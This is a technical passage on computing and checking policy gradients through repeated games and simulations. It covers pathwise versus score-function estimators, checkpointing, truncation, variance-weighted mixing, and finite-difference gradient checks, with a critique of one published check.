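In 2022, Suh and colleagues compared pathwise and score-function gradients. One task was to push a block towards a target by shoving another block into it, over 200 time steps. The pathwise gradient did better when the contact behaved like a soft spring with a stiffness of 10, but the score-function gradient did better at a stiffness of 1,000. In a tennis-like task with 21 policy parameters, the policy trained with the pathwise gradient still missed many balls, while the score-function gradient found a policy that worked. The variance of the pathwise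 gradient also overtook that of the score-function gradient on long simulations of a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic.

They prove a bound on the score-function estimator's variance that depends on the number of steps, the largest possible total reward and the slope of the agent's own policy, but not on any slopes from the environment. The total reward usually grows with the number of steps too, so the bound can grow with the cube of the episode's length. Cubic growth is fast, but still much slower than exponential growth. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) names the smoothness of the reward and the size of the one-step derivatives as the main factors in Suh and colleagues' comparison.

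A programmer can make the environment less steep. At β = 1, Stern Judging's steepest slope falls from 2.47 to 0.23. But its ratings then stay between 0.39 and 0.61, so the agent trains in a game where conduct hardly affects reputation. Suh and colleagues suggest starting with a smoothed environment and making it more realistic as training proceeds.

### Memory and checkpoints

If the program stores every intermediate value for the backward pass, memory use grows linearly with the number of rounds. Running time also grows linearly, because each round adds a fixed amount of work to both the forward and backward passes.

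Checkpointing saves memory by doing some of the work twice. In a group of 30 agents, one round-robin has 30 × 29 = 870 meetings. The program can split them into 29 segments of 30 and work as follows:

1. Run the episode forward, saving only the reputations at the start of each segment.
2. Starting with the last segment, run its 30 meetings again from the saved reputations, this time keeping every intermediate value.
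3. Sweep backward through the segment, pass the derivatives with respect to its starting reputations to the segment before it, and free the memory.

At any time, the program holds detailed records of 30 meetings instead of 870, plus the saved reputations. This requires roughly one additional forward run. Metz and colleagues note that checkpointing generally reduces the memory for N steps from N times that of a forward pass to about √N times. The rerun must use the same matches and random draws as the first run, or the derivatives will be for a different episode.

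Checkpointing keeps the gradient exact, so it does not prevent derivatives from vanishing or exploding. Memory is not a serious constraint for small games like those of Lin and colleagues, whose experiments took about eight hours in total on one Apple M3 Max processor.

### Cutting the chain short

Truncation detaches the history after a certain number of rounds. It saves memory and limits how large derivatives can grow, but it removes real effects from the gradient.

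Suppose that in every round the agent first gives and then receives, with b = 3 and c = 1. Recipients rate each gift at its size, and donors give the agent an amount equal to its reputation, again a moving average with share λ. Increasing one gift by a unit costs the agent 1. It also raises the agent's reputation by 1 − λ, and this increase then shrinks by a factor of λ in each round. If the sweep includes the return gifts from K rounds, the derivative is

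−1 + 3(1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λ^(K−1)) = 2 − 3λᴷ.

| Rounds of return gifts included | Derivative at λ = 0.9 | Derivative at λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.19 | −0.91 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −0.88 |
| 10 | 0.95 | −0.71 |
| 41 | 1.96 | 0.01 |
| All | 2 | 2 |

Cutting the graph before the partners reply reverses the sign of the derivative, as detaching the reply did in the two-round game. The program has to include more rounds when reputations change more slowly. Getting the correct sign takes four rounds at λ = 0.9 and 41 at λ = 0.99. So the averaging that keeps derivatives from exploding also makes truncation more likely to give the wrong sign.

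Cutting the graph at fixed intervals is even worse, because gifts near the end of a block lose nearly all their returns. A block needs 8 rounds at λ = 0.9 and 86 at λ = 0.99 for the average gift to have a positive derivative.

Metz and colleagues trained Ant over 400 steps, truncating backpropagation at fixed intervals. Without truncation, no setting they tried produced a useful policy. With short intervals, the robot learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet, and with long intervals it learned nothing useful. Only a narrow range of interval lengths led to walking. Clipping the gradient, which limits its size, didn't produce a working policy at any strength they tried. PPO, a standard method that uses sampled gradients, easily beat all of their pathwise results.

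A program can estimate the value of what comes after the cut instead of treating it as worthless. At λ = 0.9, a unit of reputation left at the cut will bring the agent another 3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 27. After three rounds, 0.081 of the original increase remains, worth 2.19, and adding this to −0.19 gives the correct derivative of 2. Even if the estimate is 20% too low, the derivative is 1.56, which still has the right sign. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) describes an established method of this kind, short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which differentiates through short runs and adds a value for the final state. As with surrogates, the estimate's slope has to be accurate.

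### Mixing pathwise and sampled gradients

A program can also compute both kinds of gradient and average them, giving more weight to whichever varies less. The weight on the pathwise gradient is

α = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁),

where V₀ is the variance of the score-function estimate and V₁ that of the pathwise estimate. If V₀ = 4 and V₁ = 1, then α = 0.8. When the two estimates' errors are unrelated, the mixture has a variance of 0.8, lower than either one alone.

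This rule fails in the example with 20 replies. The measured pathwise variance there is almost zero, so α is almost 1, and the mixture puts nearly all its weight on the wrong estimate. To correct this, Suh and colleagues reduce α when the two estimates differ by more than a tolerance. When Onoda and colleagues repeated the experiments, they needed tolerances from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task. In a task where a thrown ball may hit a wall, the method also stopped using the pathwise gradient when it had only 10 samples.

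Their replacement, DDCG, checks whether the derivatives are consistent with the rewards. If rewards differ a lot between episodes, a smooth reward function must have sizable or varying derivatives. In the 20-reply example, the rewards have a variance of 0.24. With the paper's standard setting, the derivatives should then have a variance of at least 33, but their measured variance is almost zero. DDCG would therefore reject the pathwise gradient and use only the score-function estimate. One setting worked for all the tasks from Suh and colleagues' paper, and changing it over a wide range made little difference.

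For robot control, Onoda and colleagues tested a simpler method, IVW-H, which calculates a separate α for each time step and each component of the action. They made contacts 10 times stiffer than usual for Ant and 50 times stiffer for Hopper, a one-legged robot. IVW-H did best on both. On Hopper, the score-function estimator alone beat the pathwise gradient alone, and on Ant both did poorly.

Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance matters more than empirical bias in these control tasks. Their evidence is that Suh and colleagues' bias check didn't improve on plain variance weighting. But Onoda and colleagues had already found that check noisy and hard to tune, so its failure to help doesn't rule out bias. Running DDCG on these tasks would have been a better test, but they didn't do so.

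Separate weights for each step would suit repeated games, since more reactions follow an early gift than a late one. The program could rely on the pathwise gradient for late gifts and shift towards the score-function gradient for early ones. It would still need a check for thresholds like DDCG's. The agent would also have to add some randomness to its gifts, because the score-function estimator gives no useful gradient for an action that never varies.

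## Checking the gradient against finite differences

If a program detaches a partner's reply by mistake, its gradient is wrong, but it still computes every reward correctly, so the error doesn't show up in the rewards. A finite difference can expose the error because it estimates the derivative from rewards alone. The program changes a parameter by a small step h, runs the episode again and divides the change in cumulative reward by h. This is too slow for training a large network, but it works well as a test.

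### Rerunning the whole episode

The second run has to let the partners react to the change. The reactive strategies that Wolfe and Plotkin study are a good test case because their payoff has an exact formula. In the earlier example with b = 1 and c = 0.5, an agent playing (0.5, 0.5) met a partner playing (0.9, 0.1). The exact derivative of the agent's payoff with respect to p, its probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates, was 0.15. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 and recomputing both players' behaviour gives a payoff of 0.251512, up from 0.25, so the finite difference is 0.1512.

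If the program saves the partner's moves from the first run and replays them in the second, the partner still cooperates in half the rounds, and each extra cooperation only lowers the agent's reward by c. The result is −0.25, which is the partial derivative. Automatic differentiation also gives −0.25 if the program detaches the partner's moves, so the two numbers would agree and the test would pass despite the error it was meant to catch.

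Replaying the order of meetings is fine as long as the policies don't affect who meets whom. Everything that depends on the policies, including gifts, ratings and reputations, has to be recomputed.

### Truncation and rounding

There are two common formulas:

- forward difference: [J(θ + h) − J(θ)] / h
- central difference: [J(θ + h) − J(θ − h)] / (2h)

Their errors follow from the Taylor expansion

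J(θ + h) = J + hJ′ + h²J″/2 + h³J‴/6 + …

Subtracting J and dividing by h gives J′ + hJ″/2 + …, so the forward difference is off by an amount roughly proportional to h. The J″ terms cancel in the central difference, which leaves J′ + h²J‴/6 + …. The terms after J′ are the truncation error in each case. Making h ten times smaller reduces this error by a factor of ten for the forward difference and a hundred for the central one.

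For the reactive payoff, the forward difference is 0.15/(1 − 0.8h) and the central difference is 0.15/(1 − 0.64h²). At h = 0.01, these are 0.1512 and 0.15001.

A very small step causes a different problem. Computers store numbers to about 16 digits in double precision and about 7 in single precision. The two rewards are nearly equal, so subtracting them cancels most of the correct digits, and dividing by h magnifies the rounding error that remains. These are the approximate sizes of both errors for the reactive payoff:

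| Step h | Truncation, forward | Truncation, central | Rounding, single precision | Rounding, double precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻² | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

In single precision, a step of 10⁻⁶ can give an error of 0.03 in a derivative of 0.15. At 10⁻⁸ the finite difference is zero, because 0.50000001 rounds to 0.5 and the parameter doesn't change. *Tools for Scientific Computing* (2021) points out that θ and θ + h usually have no exact binary representation, so the step the computer takes differs slightly from h. Dividing by the difference between the two stored parameters removes this part of the error.

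### The best step

Suppose that each computed reward is off by at most δ. The total error of the forward difference is then at most about

h|J″|/2 + 2δ/h,

which is smallest at h = 2√(δ/|J″|). For the central difference the total is h²|J‴|/6 + δ/h, and the best step is the cube root of 3δ/|J‴|. If the reward and its derivatives are all around 1, δ is close to the machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next number that the computer can store. The best steps are then roughly the square root and the cube root of the machine epsilon:

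| | Forward step | Forward error | Central step | Central error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Double precision | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The gradient-checking function in SciPy, a library for scientific computing, uses forward differences with a default step of about 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, the square root of double-precision machine epsilon.

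Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, measured these errors on a randomly initialised network. As the step shrank, the error fell and then rose, and the best steps followed the cube-root rule. In BF16, a 16-bit format popular in deep learning, the best step was about 0.3. That is far too large for a policy whose inputs and outputs run from 0 to 1, so a program that trains in BF16 has to switch formats for the test.

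δ can be much larger than the machine epsilon. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* warns of this for numerical solvers, whose own errors usually exceed machine precision. A repeated game has the same problem if the program finds a long-run payoff by simulating until it changes by less than, say, 10⁻⁶. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and J″ around 1, the best forward step is 0.002, and the usual double-precision steps give nonsense.

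Mikulski and Uhl choose the step size by trying about 50 values and keeping the one that agrees best with automatic differentiation. This suits them because they want to replace automatic differentiation during training, but it would be circular in a test of automatic differentiation. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) describes an older method, by Stepleman and Winarsky, that avoids this circularity. It shrinks the step size repeatedly and stops when successive central differences no longer get closer to each other.

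Plotting the disagreement against the step size can also reveal a missing term in the automatic derivative. The disagreement follows the V if the derivative is right, but stops falling at the size of the missing term if one has been left out.

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* mentions another option with less rounding error, the complex step. The program adds an imaginary number ih to the parameter and divides the imaginary part of the result by h. There is no subtraction, so h can be tiny without causing cancellation error. But every operation in the episode, including those in the partners' policies, has to handle complex numbers correctly, and operations such as clipping a gift to the range from 0 to 1 don't.

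### The published check

Lin and colleagues checked the gradient for one weight of agent 0's action network in their three-agent episode. Automatic differentiation gave 0.010034. They then raised the weight by 10⁻⁴, reran the whole episode with the same seed and the same order of meetings, and got a forward difference of 0.010133. They accepted the result because the gap of 0.000099 was below their threshold of 0.001.

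The gap is 1% of the derivative. Truncation can't plausibly explain it, because J″ would have to be about 2, or 200 times the first derivative. Rounding can explain it if the run used single precision, PyTorch's default. The program computes the reward of 0.115 by adding and subtracting amounts between 0.5 and 1.12, and single-precision numbers of that size are at least 2⁻²⁴ apart. The reward can therefore change only in multiples of 2⁻²⁴, even though single-precision numbers near 0.115 are 2⁻²⁷ apart. After division by 10⁻⁴, the finite difference can change only in steps of 0.000596. The published value is exactly 17 of these steps, which is the closest it could be to the automatic derivative of 16.8 steps.

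For the same reason, the close agreement is partly luck. Any derivative between about 0.0098 and 0.0104 would round to the same 17 steps.

The main weakness of this check is that the other agents' reactions barely affect the derivative in this example. PyTorch's default initial weights for the published seed reproduce the printed gifts of 0.5030 and 0.5002. With those weights, the reward that agent 0 gives up directly through its two gifts contributes about 0.01005 to the derivative, and everything that passes through the other agents contributes about −0.00002. That second contribution is 0.2% of the derivative in size and a thirtieth of the smallest change that the finite difference could detect. If the program had detached the gradient at every agent boundary, the test would still have passed, with a slightly smaller gap between the gradient and the finite difference.

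Lin and colleagues write that the check "certifies that the autograd graph is intact" across all the channels between agents, and elsewhere that the two values match to float precision. The finite difference supports neither statement, because the check's threshold of 0.001 is a tenth of the derivative and about 50 times the change that fully detaching the graph would cause, from 0.01003 to 0.01005. The graph probably was intact, since the program returned 0.01003 and the published code doesn't detach anything.

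### A stronger test

Most of the improvements cost almost nothing:

1. Run the test in double precision. PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck*, a built-in checking function, has a default step of 10⁻⁶, and its documentation warns that the check will probably fail in lower precision. In the forum thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a standard network layer appeared to have wrong derivatives, such as 0.1128 where the finite difference was 0.0894. The finite differences in the thread are all multiples of 0.0149, the same kind of rounding grid as in the published check. The advice there was to convert everything to double precision.

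2. Use central differences, which take one more run than forward differences if the program has already computed J(θ). According to PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026), gradcheck does this by default.

3. Judge the gap relative to the derivative. Checking tools usually accept a gap of up to an absolute tolerance plus a relative tolerance times the finite difference, as the documentation of NVIDIA's *warp.autograd.gradcheck* sets out. With PyTorch's defaults of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, the published pair of values would fail, since the gap is five times the limit. With NVIDIA's defaults it would pass, because they have the same step and absolute tolerance as the published check. The absolute tolerance should be far below the smallest reaction that matters. Even PyTorch's limit, 0.00002 here, is about as large as the contribution of the other agents.

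4. Cover all the parameters. Agent 0's two networks have only 92 between them, so a central difference for each takes 184 three-round episodes. For larger networks, change all the parameters at once along a random direction u of length 1 and compare [J(θ + hu) − J(θ − hu)]/(2h) with the automatic gradient's component along u. JAX's check_grads tests a single random direction, and gradcheck has a fast mode that does something similar. A few directions are safer than one, because any single direction may be nearly perpendicular to the error.

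5. Test the action and signal networks separately. In the main experiment of Lin and colleagues, the signal gradient was only 0.042 times as large as the action gradient. If it were missing altogether, a random direction through both networks would typically show an error of about 4%, and in the version where pairs don't meet again, 0.3%. A direction through the signal network alone would show an error of 100%.

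6. Use the same meetings, initial reputations and random numbers in every run. If each episode drew new ones and the reward had a standard deviation of 1, a central difference with h = 10⁻⁶ would have a standard deviation of about 700,000. Gradcheck runs identical inputs through the differentiation more than once and by default requires exactly the same result.

7. Turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Lin and colleagues did this by putting the networks in evaluation mode. That mode also helps with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each input using the average of the whole batch. If a program runs many episodes as one batch, this layer makes a gift in one episode affect the others.

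8. Look for kinks before blaming the gradient. Suppose the program clips a gift to at most 1 and the parameter sits exactly at 1. The slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and a central difference gives 0.5. Automatic differentiation returns whichever value its rule for clipping specifies. PyTorch notes that in such cases neither result has to be wrong. If the disagreement disappears when all the parameters move slightly, a kink is the likely cause.

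9. Detach each agent boundary on purpose, one at a time, and confirm that the test fails.

The last step checks whether the test can detect the mistake. Detaching leaves the rewards unchanged, so it changes the automatic derivative but not the finite difference. With the illustrative slopes for the three-agent episode, detaching agent 2's rating changes the automatic derivative for the first gift from 0.152 to −1, while the finite difference remains 0.152. The test would not detect the same mistake in the published example.

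When the reactions are this weak, differentiating another agent's gift is a better test than differentiating the reward. Agent 0's action weights affect agent 1's gift only through agent 2's rating, so if something cuts that path, the automatic derivative is exactly zero. The derivative of the reward can hide such a break, because agent 0's weights also change how much it loses by giving. Lin and colleagues draw the computation graph for the gift derivative but don't report a numerical check of it.

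The test is also worth repeating after some training. Mikulski and Uhl found that the best step depends on how smooth the network currently is, and they recalibrated it every 4,000 updates. In a repeated game, reactions may also become stronger as the policies learn, so the test can catch errors in a trained policy that it would miss in a random one.

### Sampled actions

If an agent chooses at random between cooperating and defecting, reusing the same random numbers no longer makes a small step safe. In the two-round game with random choices, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the agent's probability of cooperating was 1.4.

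A program can draw one random number for each player's choice and use it in both runs, a technique called common random numbers. With a step of 0.01, the agent's action flips in only one pair of runs in 100. The finite difference is then 200 if the partner's reply flips too and −100 if it doesn't, and in all the other pairs it is zero. The average is correct, but it takes many pairs to estimate it. To bring the standard error down to a tenth of the derivative, starting from a probability of 0.5, the program needs:

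| Random numbers | Distance between the two probabilities | Pairs of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.01 | 1.3 million |
| Common | 0.01 | 17,000 |
| Common | 0.0001 | 1.7 million |
| Common | 0.5 | 250 |

For a smooth policy, the step can be made smaller without any drawback until rounding error dominates. Here, each tenfold reduction in the step means the test needs about ten times as much computation. The wide step in the last row works only because the expected reward is exactly linear in this probability. In most games, a step that wide would introduce a large truncation error.

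To keep the random numbers fixed, the program should assign one to each player and round in advance. Otherwise, if a flipped action changes how many random numbers the rest of the episode uses, every later choice gets a different number.

For sampled estimators, it is better to compare the average estimate with the exact derivative in a game small enough to compute it. Foerster and colleagues tested DiCE this way, measuring the correlation between its estimates and the exact values. They also varied the sample size and found that a baseline was essential for accurate estimates.

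A high correlation does not show that the gradient has the right scale, though. An estimator that counts the partner's reply twice can return exactly twice the true gradient and still have a correlation of 1. Dividing the difference between the average estimate and the exact value by the standard error is more informative. A correct estimator's average should usually be within about two standard errors of the exact value, and the difference should keep shrinking as the sample grows.

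Sampling noise limits how small a bias this test can detect. For the two-round game, with the policy written as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the score-function estimates average 0.35 and have a standard deviation of 0.67. With 100,000 episodes, three standard errors are about 0.006, so the test can detect a bias of 2%. Detecting a bias of 0.1% would take about 33 million episodes.

For very short games, the program can go through every possible episode instead of sampling. Two players with two choices each, for example, have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible episodes over five rounds. The program computes the estimator's output for each episode, weights it by the episode's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the estimator's exact average, so any difference from the true derivative beyond rounding error is bias.

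### Second derivatives

An agent that differentiates through a partner's learning needs second derivatives too. The standard finite difference is

[J(θ + h) − 2J(θ) + J(θ − h)] / h².

Finite differences for second derivatives divide by h², which magnifies rounding errors much more than dividing by h. The best step is therefore larger, at about the fourth root of the machine epsilon, or 10⁻⁴ in double precision and 0.02 in single precision. In single precision, a step of 10⁻⁴ could produce errors of several units in the reactive payoff's second derivative with respect to p, which is 0.24.

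Taking a finite difference of the automatic first derivative is a more accurate way to check the second derivative. PyTorch's gradgradcheck works this way, and JAX's check_grads accepts an argument for how many orders to test. But this only shows that the second derivative is consistent with the first, so the first has to be tested separately against the rewards. Both tests are needed, because a loss can give the correct first derivative and the wrong second derivative, as the rebuilt surrogate loss does in the coin example from the DiCE paper.

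With sampled actions, gradgradcheck can give exactly the wrong verdict. Consider an episode of the two-round game in which the agent cooperates, the partner gives and the reward is 2. At θ = 0, the log-probability of cooperating has slope 0.5 and second derivative −0.25. If the check holds the sampled actions fixed, it compares these values:

| Objective | Automatic second derivative | Finite difference of the first derivative |
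|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| DiCE | 0 | −0.5 |

The surrogate loss passes a finite-difference check with fixed actions and DiCE fails it, although DiCE gives the correct average second derivative in this game and the surrogate loss does not. Fixing the actions leaves out how θ changes their probabilities, which DiCE is designed to include. The comparison therefore has to use averages over episodes, either exact or sampled.

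When the partner learns, its update must be rerun too. To check the agent's derivative for LOLA in the gift game, the program changes r, the share that the agent returns, recomputes the partner's gradient and new gift, and then computes the agent's reward. A central difference gives 0.50, which matches the full gradient. If the program replays the partner's original update instead of recomputing it, it gets −0.25, which is LookAhead's gradient.

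Even a correct estimator can be too noisy to train with. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reran the official code for LOLA with DiCE and identified the variance of the second-derivative estimates as the method's main problem. The official experiment used one fixed random seed, but performance depended strongly on the seed, so the paper reports averages over 10 seeds.

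### Episodes that amplify small changes

When an episode magnifies tiny differences, a correct gradient can fail the test. In the Stern Judging example with 20 replies, the derivative at a first gift of 0.5 is about 70 million, but gifts just above and just below 0.5 end at opposite extremes. The central difference therefore depends almost entirely on the step:

| Step | Central difference |
|---|---|
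| 10⁻⁴ | About 4,900 |
| 10⁻⁶ | About 490,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | About 70 million |

The last row requires double precision. In single precision, no step size works because even the smallest possible change to the first gift sends the episode to one of its two ends. Testing the first few rounds and then adding more helps distinguish this problem from a broken computation graph. If the graph is cut at a boundary, an error appears as soon as the episode is long enough for the missing reaction to matter, and a smaller step doesn't remove it.

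Automatic differentiation and finite differences can also agree when both are misleading, which is easier to miss. At a first gift of 0.51, both the automatic derivative and a small finite difference are practically zero. If the first gift is random, the two methods agree in almost every sampled episode, but both miss nearly all of the effect of raising its mean. The same happens with a partner that gives only to agents with a reputation above 0.5, because both derivatives are zero everywhere except at the threshold.

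### Limits of a passed test

Passing the test shows that the program differentiates its own simulation correctly, but not that the simulation resembles the real partners. In the two-round game with b = 2 and c = 1, the real partner returned 80% of every gift, so the true derivative is 0.6. With the surrogate that returns 0.4 whatever the size of the gift, automatic differentiation gives −1, and so does a finite difference that reruns the episode. Finding this error requires finite differences in real play, where the agent changes its gifts and measures what the partner returns.

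The test also cannot detect a mistake in the objective. If the code in this example added the partner's reward to the agent's own, both methods would return a derivative of 1.8 with respect to the gift instead of 0.6, because they differentiate the same sum. The programmer has to check the reward separately, for example by working out a short episode by hand.

A correct gradient of the right objective does not necessarily lead to cooperation. Against the less reciprocal partner, which plays (0.6, 0.4), central differences confirm the derivative of −0.15, and an agent that follows it learns to defect.
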